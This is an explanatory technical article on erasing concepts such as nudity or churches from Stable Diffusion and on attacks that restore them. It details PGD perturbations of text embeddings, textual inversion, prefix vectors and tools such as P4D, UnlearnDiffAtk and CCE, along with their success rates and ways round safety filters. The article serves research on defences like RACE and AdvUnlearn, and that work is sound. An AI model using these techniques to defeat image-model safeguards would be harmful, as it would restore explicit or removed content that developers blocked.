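# Adversarial perturbations of text embeddings in text-to-image models: projected gradient descent and training against it

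## How a text prompt controls the image, and how a concept is erased

A text-to-image diffusion model generates a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. The network that removes the noise receives the prompt only as a text embedding, a table of numbers that a separate network, the text encoder, produces from the words. This embedding guides every step. An adversarial perturbation of a text embedding is a small change to those numbers, optimised to alter the image the model generates. It can, for example, make a model generate a church after its developers have trained it not to. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for finding such changes while keeping their size under a fixed limit. Several research groups train models on the perturbations that PGD finds, to make the models resistant to them.

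Much of this research uses Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open model from 2022. Newer models produce better images, but some still use v1.4's text encoder, CLIP-L/14. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026) lists it as one of the two or three text encoders in SDXL, SD3.5 and FLUX.

### From prompt to picture

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) divides Stable Diffusion into a text encoder, a denoising network and an autoencoder that compresses and restores images. Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* runs prompts such as "A picture of a puppy" through Stable Diffusion v1.4 one operation at a time.

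A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 49,408. "Puppy" is number 6829. The tokenizer puts a start marker in front and fills the rest of the sequence with end markers up to a length of 77. It cuts off longer prompts. For this prompt, 71 of the 77 positions hold end markers. Each token number selects a row of 768 numbers, called the token embedding, from a lookup table. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, and the sum goes into the text encoder.

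The text encoder is a transformer from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It is causal, so the output at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it. The notebook demonstrates this by swapping the token embedding for "puppy" with that of another word. The output rows before the swapped position stay the same, the rows from that position onward change, and the picture no longer shows a puppy. The notebook then averages the token embeddings of "puppy" and "skunk" and gets an animal halfway between the two. The encoder can process this averaged vector like any other, even though it doesn't correspond to any word in the vocabulary.

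The text encoder outputs the text embedding c, which consists of 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. *GLIGEN* (2023) gives the same dimensions for Stable Diffusion. All 77 vectors go to the denoising network, although CLIP's training concentrated on the vector at the end marker, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points out, and shaped the others only indirectly. *STEDiff* (2026) adds that later positions accumulate the meaning of earlier ones, so a single end marker already carries a good deal of the prompt's content. The idea "puppy" is therefore not confined to one vector of c.

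The denoising network is a U-Net, an image-processing network that works at several resolutions, and it takes in the text through layers of cross-attention. Bui (2025), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, writes the operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the queries Q come from the half-finished picture, and the keys K and values V are linear projections of the text embedding; d is the length of the key vectors. At each location in the picture, the softmax produces 77 weights that add up to one. Each weight is the share of information that this location takes from one token, as *Reason out Your Layout* (2023) explains.

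Generation starts by filling a 4 × 64 × 64 grid, called the latent, with random numbers. The final picture, at 512 × 512 pixels in three colours, holds 48 times as many numbers. At each step the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent, and a scheduler removes part of it. The notebook uses 30 steps to generate its picture of a puppy. The autoencoder's decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

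### The denoising loss and guidance

The U-Net acquires this ability from a single training objective. In the notation of Kim, Min and Yang (2024), in *R.A.C.E*, it is

L = E[ ‖n − Φ(z_t, t, c)‖² ].

Training starts from a captioned image, which the autoencoder compresses to a latent z. The program draws noise n from a standard Gaussian distribution and mixes it with z to give z_t. The timestep t, also drawn at random, sets how much noise is mixed in (v1.4 has 1,000 timesteps). The denoising network Φ then predicts n from z_t, t and the caption's text embedding c. The loss is E‖n − Φ(z_t, t, c)‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared errors and E is the average over images, captions, timesteps and draws of noise. A network with a low loss can separate the noise from the image when given the caption.

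During training the developers left out the caption 10% of the time, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers v1.4. The network thus learned to predict noise without a description as well. This unconditional prediction is written Φ(z_t, t), and in practice it comes from running the network with an empty prompt. Having both predictions makes classifier-free guidance possible:

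Φ̃(z_t, t, c) = Φ(z_t, t) + α [Φ(z_t, t, c) − Φ(z_t, t)].

The term in brackets is the change that the prompt makes to the prediction. With α = 1, the formula returns the ordinary conditional prediction. Users set α higher (7.5 in the notebook's first example) to make the image match the prompt more closely than the conditional prediction alone would.

### Why developers turned to erasure

CompVis, the group that published the model, warns on the model card that the training data contain adult material and that the model is not fit for products without further safety mechanisms. The first release included a checker that examined each finished picture and censored it if necessary. But the code and weights were public, so anyone running the model at home could switch the checker off.

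Filtering the training data avoids that problem but takes a lot of computation, because the model must be retrained. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and trained again. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that this took 150,000 GPU-hours, but CompVis gives exactly that figure for version 1, so it is safest to treat it as an order of magnitude. The filtering was also incomplete. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector flagged exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. Bui adds that requests to remove content keep arriving, and retraining from scratch for each one is impractical.

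Concept erasure changes a trained model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept. Kim and Qi also count methods that intervene during generation without changing the weights. Changing the weights is attractive because a user cannot simply delete the safeguard. Gandikota and colleagues' method needed only the name of the concept and a short fine-tuning run, and it reduced the number of flagged pictures on the same 4,703 prompts to 134. Later attacks brought erased concepts back, contradicting their claim that the result "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

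### The ESD target

Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), starts from a wish about probabilities. Let P₀(x) be the probability that the original model generates image x, and P₀(c|x) the probability, according to that same model, that x shows the concept c. The new model should satisfy

P_new(x) ∝ P₀(x) / P₀(c|x)^η,

with η a positive number that sets the strength. For an obvious church, P₀("church"|x) is close to one and the division changes little. For everything else it is small, and the division raises the weight. Once the probabilities again sum to one, churches have become rare.

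Diffusion models work with the gradient of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. Bayes' rule says that P₀(c|x) = P₀(x|c) P₀(c) / P₀(x), and P₀(c) drops out of the gradient because it does not depend on x. That leaves

∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P₀(x) − η [∇log P₀(x|c) − ∇log P₀(x)].

A result known as Tweedie's formula connects these gradients to noise predictions: at a given timestep, the two differ only by a constant factor. Every term carries the same factor, so the predictions can take the place of the gradients. With Φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original network, the target is

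Φ₀(z_t, t) − η [Φ₀(z_t, t, c) − Φ₀(z_t, t)],

and the ESD loss is the average squared distance between this target and Φ_θ(z_t, t, c), the prediction of the network in training. The target has the form of the guidance formula with the sign reversed.

Suppose, for example, that for one entry of the latent the original network predicts 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the prompt "church". With a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. The ESD target with η = 1 is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If the erased network reproduces that target and its unconditional prediction is still 0.2, the guided prediction becomes 0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05. The prompt "church" now steers the image away from churches, and guidance amplifies the effect.

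The network therefore learns to respond to the concept's name as the original network would respond to a request for its opposite. The loss doesn't require the knowledge of churches to disappear from the weights, and it doesn't specify what should appear in the church's place. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for replacing erased concepts with completely unrelated content. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2023) instead train the model to treat the unwanted concept as a chosen anchor concept, which for "Van Gogh" might be "art".

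ESD's loss also covers less than its derivation. The formula for P_new describes everything the new model generates, with any prompt or none, but the loss is computed only where the text input is c. The network's behaviour at nearby embeddings depends on how the fine-tuning generalises.

In each training step, the network being trained partly denoises a random latent under the prompt "church", which gives z_t. A frozen copy of the network predicts the noise in z_t with and without the prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. It then adjusts the trainable weights slightly to bring the trained network's prediction closer to that target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this step 1,000 times and use no images from outside the model.

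The choice of which weights to train affects how broadly a concept is erased. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, so its effect depends on the concept's name appearing in the prompt. ESD-u changes all the other layers of the U-Net and removes the concept more broadly. Erasing "Van Gogh" with ESD-u also removed traces of his style from other artists' styles, while ESD-x left those styles mostly intact. In a small study of five contemporary artists and artistic topics, 13 participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as a set of real works. Imitations by the unedited model averaged 3.21, close to the 3.85 for genuine works, and ESD-x lowered the average for imitations to 1.12.

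Objects were harder to erase. The researchers trained ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased, generated 500 pictures per class and classified them with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The table shows the share of pictures that the classifier labelled as the intended object, for some of the ten classes.

| Erased class | Erased class, original model | Erased class, after ESD-u | Nine other classes, original model | Nine other classes, after ESD-u |
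|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6% | 0.4% | 75.8% | 49.4% |
| Church | 73.8% | 54.2% | 78.7% | 71.6% |
| Cassette player | 15.6% | 0.6% | 85.1% | 64.5% |
| Parachute | 98.0% | 23.8% | 76.0% | 65.4% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% | 12.6% | 78.2% | 63.2% |

Erasing "French horn" with ESD removed nearly all recognisable French horns, but also a third of the recognisable pictures in the other classes. Erasing "church" mostly failed, because ESD tended to remove the crosses and leave the building. Raising η strengthens the erasure but also does more damage to unrelated concepts. In models with nudity erased, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered the classifier's accuracy on unrelated objects by 7%, while η = 10 removed 92% and lowered it by 34%.

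Despite these flaws, ESD became the common starting point. *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the ESD loss by default, and Kim, Min and Yang also build on ESD. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) still uses ESD as a baseline and describes a version of the loss for newer flow-matching models, which predict a velocity instead of noise.

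### Access and measurement

Tests of an erased model give the attacker different levels of access. A white-box attack uses the gradients of the denoising network, which measure how small changes to the input would change the loss, while a black-box attack works without them. Anyone who downloads open weights has white-box access, so resistance to black-box attacks alone is weak evidence that a model meant for open release will withstand attack.

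Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts whose picture a classifier judges to show the erased concept. The ASR depends on the classifier as much as on the model. In the table above, the classifier recognised only 15.6% of the cassette players that the unedited model drew, so a low ASR for that class would be weak evidence of erasure. The detection threshold can also change the result. In Bui's tests, a detector flagged 5.32% of one ESD model's pictures at a confidence threshold of 0.3 and 0.23% at 0.8. The figures for UCE, a rival method that edits the cross-attention weights directly, were 6.87% and 0.21%, so ESD did better at the lower threshold and UCE was slightly ahead at the higher one. Those tests used ordinary prompts without an attack, but an ASR relies on the same kind of judgement. An ASR also covers only the attacks that somebody ran,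 and a stronger search may succeed where those failed.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors for real (r) and generated (g) pictures:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½).

A lower FID is better. FID compares whole collections of images, so it does not measure whether any single picture matches its prompt, and damage to a few concepts can leave the score almost unchanged. Gandikota and colleagues' model with nudity erased scored 13.68 on 30,000 everyday captions, better than the original's 14.50. They suggest that it scored better because the reference photographs contain no nudity. But at the same setting, η = 1, they had measured the 7% loss of accuracy on unrelated objects.

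The CLIP score is the similarity between CLIP's vector for a picture and its vector for the prompt, and higher is better. It detects a model whose images don't match its prompts, but it is a coarse measure. In the same test, the original model scored 0.1592, the erased one 0.1585, and the real photographs 0.1561, lower than any of the generated sets. The result also depends on the choice of prompts. Bui used CLIP scores to compare models concept by concept and found that erasing "garbage truck" harmed "bus" far more than distant or neutral concepts. An average over everyday captions can easily hide such damage.

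## Where a perturbation can enter the text input

A prompt starts as a string of characters, which is converted into token numbers, then token embeddings, and finally the text embedding c that the denoising network receives. An attacker can change any of these representations. Changing a later one gives the attacker more freedom but requires more control over the software that runs the model.

### Characters and tokens

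Anyone who can type a prompt can change its characters. Kim and colleagues note that hosted services such as Midjourney rely mainly on text prompts, so this entry point matters most for those services. Submitting an adversarial prompt requires no access to the model's weights, although finding one may require it.

Changing characters in a prompt has an effect only through the tokens that result. If a user misspells "church", the tokenizer usually splits the word into fragments from its vocabulary, and the encoder receives the vectors of those fragments. The start marker and one end marker take up two of the 77 positions, leaving at most 75 for the prompt. Researchers can tighten this limit by restricting how many tokens an attack may add or replace.

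Five free token positions give about 3 × 10²³ combinations, far too many to try one by one. Gradients don't apply directly to token numbers either, because the numbers are only labels, and neighbouring numbers need not belong to related words.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) sort text attacks into two groups. Vocabulary substitution replaces explicit words with euphemisms or indirect descriptions, so the prompt still reads like ordinary language. Symbol injection adds fragments that look meaningless to a reader but bring the prompt's embedding closer to that of the unwanted concept. The researchers tested existing collections of both on an ESD model with nudity erased, generating three pictures per prompt. Success rates were between 21% and 39% for the three collections of substitution prompts and between 51% and 85% for the three collections of symbol-injection prompts.

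### Token embeddings

An attacker who can add rows to the lookup table is not limited to the existing vocabulary. The usual method is textual inversion, which was designed for personalisation. A user adds a placeholder token and learns a vector for it from a few pictures, such as photos of a pet, while all the model's weights stay fixed. The placeholder then works in any prompt, like an ordinary word. The same procedure becomes an attack if the pictures show a concept that was erased from the model. The number of new vectors limits the change, but even one vector has 768 adjustable numbers, and textual inversion does not limit how large they can be.

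In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps an attacker. They erased ten everyday classes, such as "airplane" and "cat", from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used an object detector to count the pictures that still showed the erased class. They learned each embedding over 1,500 optimisation steps and inserted it into simple prompts. The table gives the share of pictures showing the erased class for ESD and UCE.

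| Input | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% |
| The same, with noise added to the reference pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% |

The original model drew the requested class in 96.1% of pictures, so an embedding learned on the erased model undid almost all of the erasure. An embedding learned on the original model was much less effective, but adding a little random noise to the reference pictures recovered a good part of the difference. Weng and colleagues attribute this to the noise shifting the meaning of the learned embedding, which makes it harder to suppress.

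They consider white-box access rarely realistic, and Kim and Qi also call access to the denoising network rare in practice. That is reasonable for hosted services, but not for open models. The lower half of the table applies to a service that keeps its weights private but lets customers upload their own embeddings. An attacker could learn an embedding on a public model with the same architecture and then upload it. A service that accepts only text would not be exposed to this attack.

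### An extra prefix vector

An attacker can also leave the words of the prompt unchanged and insert one or more extra vectors between the start marker and the first word. Because the encoder is causal, a vector inserted there affects the output rows of all the words after it. The same vector placed after the last word would affect only the rows of the end markers.

Each extra vector takes up one of the 75 free positions, so the length of the prompt limits how many fit. Researchers can also limit the size of each vector. The same prefix can go in front of many prompts, whereas a changed embedding for "church" affects only prompts that contain that token.

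To use a freely chosen prefix vector, an attacker needs the same access as for a learned token embedding, either open weights or a service that accepts custom embeddings. If the attacker restricts the prefix to vectors from the vocabulary, anyone can type it as text. P4D, a related attack and one of the standard test attacks, inserts trainable tokens into a prompt and optimises their embeddings, according to Qi and colleagues.

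### The text embedding

The last entry point is the text embedding c, the encoder's output. Kim and colleagues add their perturbation δ here, so the denoising network receives c + δ. They let each of the 59,136 numbers in c change by at most ε = 0.1 in either direction, and all of them can change at once.

To use such a perturbation, an attacker must pass the denoising network an array of numbers in place of a prompt. With open weights, this takes a few lines of code. A hosted service that accepts only text computes c on its own machines, so its users cannot do this. An attacker who has the weights can also use methods that don't involve the text input. For example, Weng and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on a few samples restored erased concepts.

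A perturbation of c is also easier to find than one of the token embeddings. The gradient for the token embeddings has to pass back through both the denoising network and the text encoder, and Mahajan, Rahman and colleagues (2023) report in *Prompting Hard or Hardly Prompting* that it becomes very small by the time it reaches the input layer. A perturbation of c enters after the text encoder, so its gradient only has to pass through the denoising network.

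### Why vectors allow more than text

The vocabulary has 49,408 token embeddings in a 768-dimensional space, and almost every point in that space matches no token. An unconstrained search will therefore usually end at a vector that no typed token can produce. Mahajan and colleagues observe that embeddings learned by textual inversion typically lie far from those of the original vocabulary.

The obvious remedy, replacing the learned vector with the nearest token embedding, can destroy the vector's effect. Suppose that token embeddings had only two numbers, with "church" at (1, 0), "tower" at (0, 1) and "barn" at (0, 0), and that the vector (0.6, 0.5) made an erased model draw churches. The nearest token is "church", at a distance of 0.64, compared with 0.78 for the other two. Rounding would therefore return the word that developers trained the model not to respond to.

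Rounding real embeddings to tokens often produces gibberish. In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) compared methods that recover a prompt from a picture. Those that optimise continuous embeddings and then convert them to tokens produced disjointed text, though it can still trigger particular visual features. Mahajan and colleagues try to reduce what is lost in this conversion by rounding to the vocabulary throughout the search. At each step, their method, PH2P, evaluates the rounded vectors and uses the result to update the unrounded ones.

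The text embedding c can take even more values that no prompt can produce. Every prompt begins with the same start marker, and the causal encoder computes the first of c's 77 vectors from that marker alone, so this vector is identical for all prompts. Any perturbation that changes it creates a text embedding that no typed prompt can match.

Qi and colleagues met the same restriction at the other end of the prompt. Their defence, SafeGuider, is a filter that uses a single row of c, the one at the end-of-text marker, to judge whether a prompt is safe. To test it, they replaced this row in a harmful prompt's text embedding with the corresponding row from a harmless prompt. The altered embedding could get past the filter, but they could not turn it back into a coherent prompt. They explain that self-attention makes the rows depend on one another, so changing one row by hand makes the embedding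 inconsistent. They give no figures for this test, but their explanation fits how the encoder works. A prompt's words determine its end-of-text row, so a row taken from another prompt will generally not match them.

The researchers also tried to change the end-of-text row indirectly, by optimising the text of the prompt. They counted an attack as successful if the prompt passed the filter and still produced a harmful picture. The success rate rose from 0.46% to at most 1.84%. When they optimised only for passing the filter, 7.34% of the prompts got through, but only 13.33% of those produced harmful pictures. An attacker who can change only the text cannot adjust the end-of-text row independently of the rest. Someone running an open model could feed the altered embedding straight to the denoising network, but could also just remove the filter.

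### The test attacks and ESD's scores

Researchers test erased models with a handful of published attacks, most of which yield text:

- PEZ needs CLIP but not the denoising network, and yields text.
- Ring-A-Bell, which *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes as model-agnostic, needs no access to the denoising network and yields text.
- MMA, short for MMA-Diffusion, uses CLIP as a stand-in for the model under attack and yields text prompts.
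- PH2P needs the diffusion model and its text encoder, and yields text.
- P4D needs the gradients of the denoising network and yields text.
- UnlearnDiffAtk also needs those gradients and yields text.
- CCE needs the denoising network and yields a vector, which serves as a new token embedding.

PEZ counts as a black-box attack, although it optimises its prompts with CLIP, whose weights are public.

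*SuMa*, a paper on another erasure method, compares CCE with UnlearnDiffAtk. Both lower the same denoising loss, but CCE keeps whatever vector it finds, while UnlearnDiffAtk must produce a prompt. At each position, UnlearnDiffAtk assigns every token in the vocabulary a weight, with the weights summing to one, and selects the token with the largest weight. It therefore searches a narrower space, which *SuMa* gives as the main reason many defences withstand UnlearnDiffAtk and only a few withstand CCE.

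The difference is smaller and less consistent in the paper's results for models without adversarial training. After Kumari and colleagues' anchor-concept method had erased "English springer", a breed of dog, CCE succeeded in 87% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 70%. For "garbage truck", both succeeded in 69%. When a model is this easy to attack, an attacker gains less from being free to choose any vector.

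ESD is similarly weak without training against attacks. The following table shows the ASR Kim and colleagues measured, as a fraction between 0 and 1.

| Erased concept | Ordinary prompts | PEZ | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Van Gogh | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Church | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Parachute | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
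| Golf ball | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

On ordinary prompts, all five concepts appear to be largely gone. Using only text that a user could type, UnlearnDiffAtk brings back nudity for 80% of its prompts, churches for 68% and golf balls for only 16%. These scores depend on the test setup. Without any attack, Gandikota and colleagues' own ESD model still drew churches in over half of its pictures, compared with 16% here, so the figures are most useful for comparing attacks within the same experiment.

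PEZ, which works without access to the denoising network, did worse than ordinary prompts for every concept in the table. But keeping that network private is not enough to make a hosted service safe. In Weng and colleagues' tests, Ring-A-Bell, which also works without the network, raised the share of ESD's pictures showing the erased class from 26.5% to 66.7%.

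## The loss that a perturbation lowers

A gradient-based attack needs a loss, a number that falls as the input gets closer to restoring the erased concept. A classifier's score for the finished picture would be the most direct choice, but computing its gradient would require backpropagating through the decoder and every denoising step. The denoising loss from the model's original training takes far less computation, since it needs only one run of the denoising network. It can guide an attack because it also measures how well a text embedding fits a picture.

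### Classifying pictures by denoising error

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned Stable Diffusion into an image classifier without any further training. Their method takes a picture x and a list of captions c₁ to c_N, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a given caption belongs to the picture:

p(c_i|x) = p(c_i) p(x|c_i) / Σ_j p(c_j) p(x|c_j).

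Giving every caption the same prior probability, 1/N, makes the priors cancel. That leaves p(x|c_i), the probability density the model assigns to the image x under caption c_i.

The model can reach the same picture from noise along countless paths, and p(x|c) is an integral over all of them, which is intractable. Li and colleagues use a lower bound in its place. Let z be the picture's latent, z₁ to z_T its increasingly noisy versions, and q the fixed process that adds the noise. Then

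log p(z|c) = log E_q[ p(z, z₁, …, z_T | c) / q(z₁, …, z_T | z) ]
≥ E_q[ log ( p(z, z₁, …, z_T | c) / q(z₁, …, z_T | z) ) ],

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. On the right-hand side, nearly every denoising step contributes a comparison between two Gaussian distributions. Each comparison reduces to the squared error of the predicted noise, multiplied by a weight that depends on the timestep.

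Li and colleagues then simplify. They drop the term for the last denoising step, which is small next to the sum over 1,000 timesteps, and set all the weights to 1, because other weightings made the classifier less accurate. Up to a constant and a scale factor, the bound becomes −L(c), where

L(c) = E[ ‖n − Φ(z_t, t, c)‖² ]

is the denoising loss for this one picture, averaged over timesteps and draws of noise. Putting it into Bayes' rule gives

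p(c_i|x) ≈ exp(−L(c_i)) / Σ_j exp(−L(c_j)).

The classifier therefore picks the caption with the lowest noise-prediction error. Suppose the error L is 4.0 for "church", 4.7 for "barn" and 6.0 for "golf ball". The three exponentials are in the ratio 1 : 0.50 : 0.14, so the probabilities are about 61%, 30% and 8%. Only the differences between the errors matter, so adding 10 to all three would not change the probabilities. The ranking can still be wrong, because the bound may be looser for one caption than for another.

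A program estimates L(c) from a limited number of random timesteps and noise draws. For a photo of a Great Pyrenees dog, Li and colleagues found that the error varied widely from one draw of noise to the next, but the gap between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed", another breed, was much steadier. They therefore test every caption on the same draws. Their classifier still takes 18 seconds on a single graphics card to classify a picture from a dataset of pets, because it tries each class 25 times and then tries the five with the lowest error another 225 times. When they allowed only one timestep per class, accuracy was highest near t = 500, the middle of the noise schedule.

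### From choosing a caption to optimising one

A classifier picks the best caption for a picture from a fixed list. An attacker can instead adjust the text embedding itself until the erased model's denoising error is low for a chosen picture, such as a photo of a church. Kim and colleagues describe textual inversion as a targeted attack that optimises the embedding to regenerate a given picture. Attacks on ordinary image classifiers change the picture until the classifier assigns it the wrong label.

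Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, derive the attack loss from the classifier. They look for the embedding c_adv that maximises p(c_adv|x), and use an inequality to remove the other captions from the formula. There is also a shorter route. If c_adv is one of the captions on the list, dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(−L(c_adv)) gives

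p(c_adv|x) = 1 / (1 + K exp(L(c_adv))),

where K is the sum of exp(−L(c_j)) over the other captions. K doesn't depend on c_adv, so anything that lowers L(c_adv) raises the probability. The attacker can ignore the other captions and simply minimise the denoising loss.

Such a search can succeed against ESD because ESD trains the network only at c, the embedding of "church". The training raises the error on pictures of churches at c, but the error at c + δ may still be low.

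A low loss does not guarantee that the model will generate a church. The loss measures how well the network removes noise from a latent that already contains a church, whereas generation starts from pure noise. A perturbation could help the network clean up a half-visible church without helping it form one from pure noise. Attackers therefore still have to generate pictures and check them.

### The true noise or the original model's prediction

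The defences that train against embedding perturbations use two versions of this loss. Kim and colleagues, in their defence RACE, look for the perturbation that solves

minimise ‖n − Φ_θ(z̃_t, t, c + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where Φ_θ is the erased network and z̃_t is a noisy latent of a picture that shows the concept. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no single number in δ may exceed ε in size, and PGD enforces it during the search. The loss is lowest when the erased network predicts the noise that is actually in the latent.

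Zhang and colleagues, in their defence AdvUnlearn, compare the erased network with the original one, Φ₀:

minimise E[ ‖Φ_θ(z_t, t, c′) − Φ₀(z_t, t, c)‖² ],

where c is the ordinary prompt for the concept and c′ is the altered prompt. They limit c′ either by the number of tokens that differ from c or by using a continuous perturbation among the token embeddings. In practice they usually optimise a prefix vector. The loss is lowest when the erased network responds to the altered prompt as the original network responds to "church".

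In the earlier example, the original network predicts 0.5 for an entry of the latent with the prompt "church", and the erased network predicts −0.1. If the true noise in that entry is 0.6, the erased network's squared error is 0.49 against the true noise and 0.36 against the original network's prediction. A perturbation that raised the erased network's prediction to 0.5 would reduce the error against the original network's prediction to zero and the error against the true noise to 0.01.

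That remaining error comes from the part of the noise that no network can predict. Let m be the average noise over all the pictures of the concept that could have produced the latent z_t. Averaged over pictures and noise, the loss against the true noise splits into two parts:

E‖n − Φ_θ‖² = E‖n − m‖² + E‖m − Φ_θ‖².

The term E‖n − m‖² does not depend on the perturbation. The original network learned to approximate m, so Zhang and colleagues' loss is close to the other term. With a perfect original network and enough samples, both losses would be lowest at the same perturbation. With few samples they can differ, because a search that matches the true noise may also fit chance features of those samples.

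The losses also differ in what an attacker needs. Matching the original network's prediction requires the original weights, which are public for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Matching the true noise requires only the erased model and a picture of the concept. Among the standard test attacks, P4D compares the erased network with a frozen copy of the original, while UnlearnDiffAtk uses no second network and relies on the erased model's ability to classify.

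Neither defence needs photos of the concept for training. According to Yin and colleagues, existing methods use a frozen diffusion model to partly denoise random noise under the concept's prompt, and take the result as the noisy latent. In RACE's algorithm, n is the initial random noise, so it is only a substitute for the noise that remains in the latent after the network's predictions have changed it.

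Zhang and colleagues suggest that the choice of loss affects test results. After they trained a model to withhold nudity, the attack P4D succeeded in 19.72% of cases and UnlearnDiffAtk in 21.13%. They expected P4D to do worse because it uses the same loss as their training. But P4D also did slightly worse on an ESD model without adversarial training (71.27% against 73.24%), so the gap is weak evidence that the defence is tuned to one loss.

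### Attacking at a single timestep

Both losses are averages over timesteps, and earlier attacks optimised over a wide range of them. Kim and colleagues tested whether optimising at one timestep is enough. They used an ESD model with nudity erased and 142 prompts from I2P, a benchmark of prompts that lead to inappropriate pictures. For each prompt, the network denoised a latent from timestep 1,000 down to a chosen timestep t*. PGD then searched for a perturbation δ that lowered the loss at t* alone, and denoising continued with c + δ in place of c. The researchers repeated this for t* at intervals of 100 and computed the ASR for each.

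The erased concept came back even though each search used only one timestep, and the ASR rose as t* went beyond 500. Kim and colleagues also ran the attack on models with "Van Gogh" and "church" erased, and both concepts reappeared.

Perturbations found at noisier timesteps have longer to act, so the rising curve does not prove that they are better. Generation runs from high timesteps to low ones, so the perturbed embedding guides about 90% of the schedule with t* = 900 but only about 20% with t* = 200. A perturbation found late in the process is also applied after much of the picture has taken shape. Separating a perturbation's quality from the time it has to act would require finding one at each t* and applying each from the start of generation. The pattern also differs from that of Li and colleagues' classifier, which was most accurate at t = 500, but telling captions apart is a different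 task from changing the course of generation, and the best timestep need not be the same for both.

The attack's speed matters because adversarial training repeats the attack at every weight update. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a search with K steps makes training take nearly K times as long. Yin and colleagues timed both defences. RACE took 30 minutes to find 1,000 perturbations (1.8 seconds each) and another 42 minutes to update the network. AdvUnlearn took 950 minutes to find 800 (about 71 seconds each) and another 220 minutes for the updates. ESD without any attack took 40 minutes in total. AdvUnlearn is slower than RACE partly because it uses 30 search steps instead of 10, its gradients also pass through the text encoder, and, according to Yin and colleagues, it draws a new sample at every step.

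### How many samples the search uses

A search that uses only one timestep and one draw of noise may find a perturbation that works well for that sample and poorly for others. Yin and colleagues measured this on three ESD models that they had only partly trained to withhold "Van Gogh", nudity and "church". Every search took ten optimisation steps and matched the true noise, but the number of samples varied:

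- With 100 samples, the search averaged the loss over ten timesteps at each step and drew new ones for the next.
- With 10 samples, it used one timestep and one draw of noise per step, as Yin and colleagues say AdvUnlearn does.
- With a single sample, it kept the same timestep and noise throughout, as RACE does.

For each concept and method, they optimised 100 embeddings, generated one picture from each and used CLIP to compare the pictures with a description such as "an image of a church". The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100.

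| Samples | Van Gogh | Nudity | Church | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27.27 | 26.16 | 25.23 | 26.22 |
| 10 | 27.24 | 23.35 | 24.32 | 24.97 |
| 1 | 24.77 | 22.64 | 23.95 | 23.79 |

The average score falls at each stage, but the size and timing of the drop vary by concept. For "Van Gogh", 10 samples worked as well as 100, and nearly all of the drop came between 10 and one. For nudity, most of it came between 100 and 10. The scores for "church" changed least, by a total of 1.28 points. In another test by the same researchers, pictures generated while their own defence was erasing "church" averaged 20.22, and the defence had removed nearly all churches by the halfway point. Compared with that average, even the single-sample search recovered a good part of the concept.

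In the largest search, the ten timesteps within each step share a single draw of noise, so the search uses no more draws than the one with 10 samples. Its advantage therefore comes from covering more timesteps. Kim and colleagues' experiment found that one timestep is enough to bring a concept back, but a search over many timesteps tends to bring it back more faithfully.

Li and colleagues could compare two captions reliably on the same few draws because neither caption had been fitted to those draws. An attacker optimises hundreds or thousands of numbers on the draws it uses, so some of the reduction in loss may not carry over to other draws.

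The comparison resembles RACE more closely than AdvUnlearn. With 30 search steps, AdvUnlearn uses 30 samples per perturbation if it draws a new one at each step. It also matches the original network's prediction, which contains less of the random noise. The middle row of the table may therefore underrate the perturbations that AdvUnlearn trains on.

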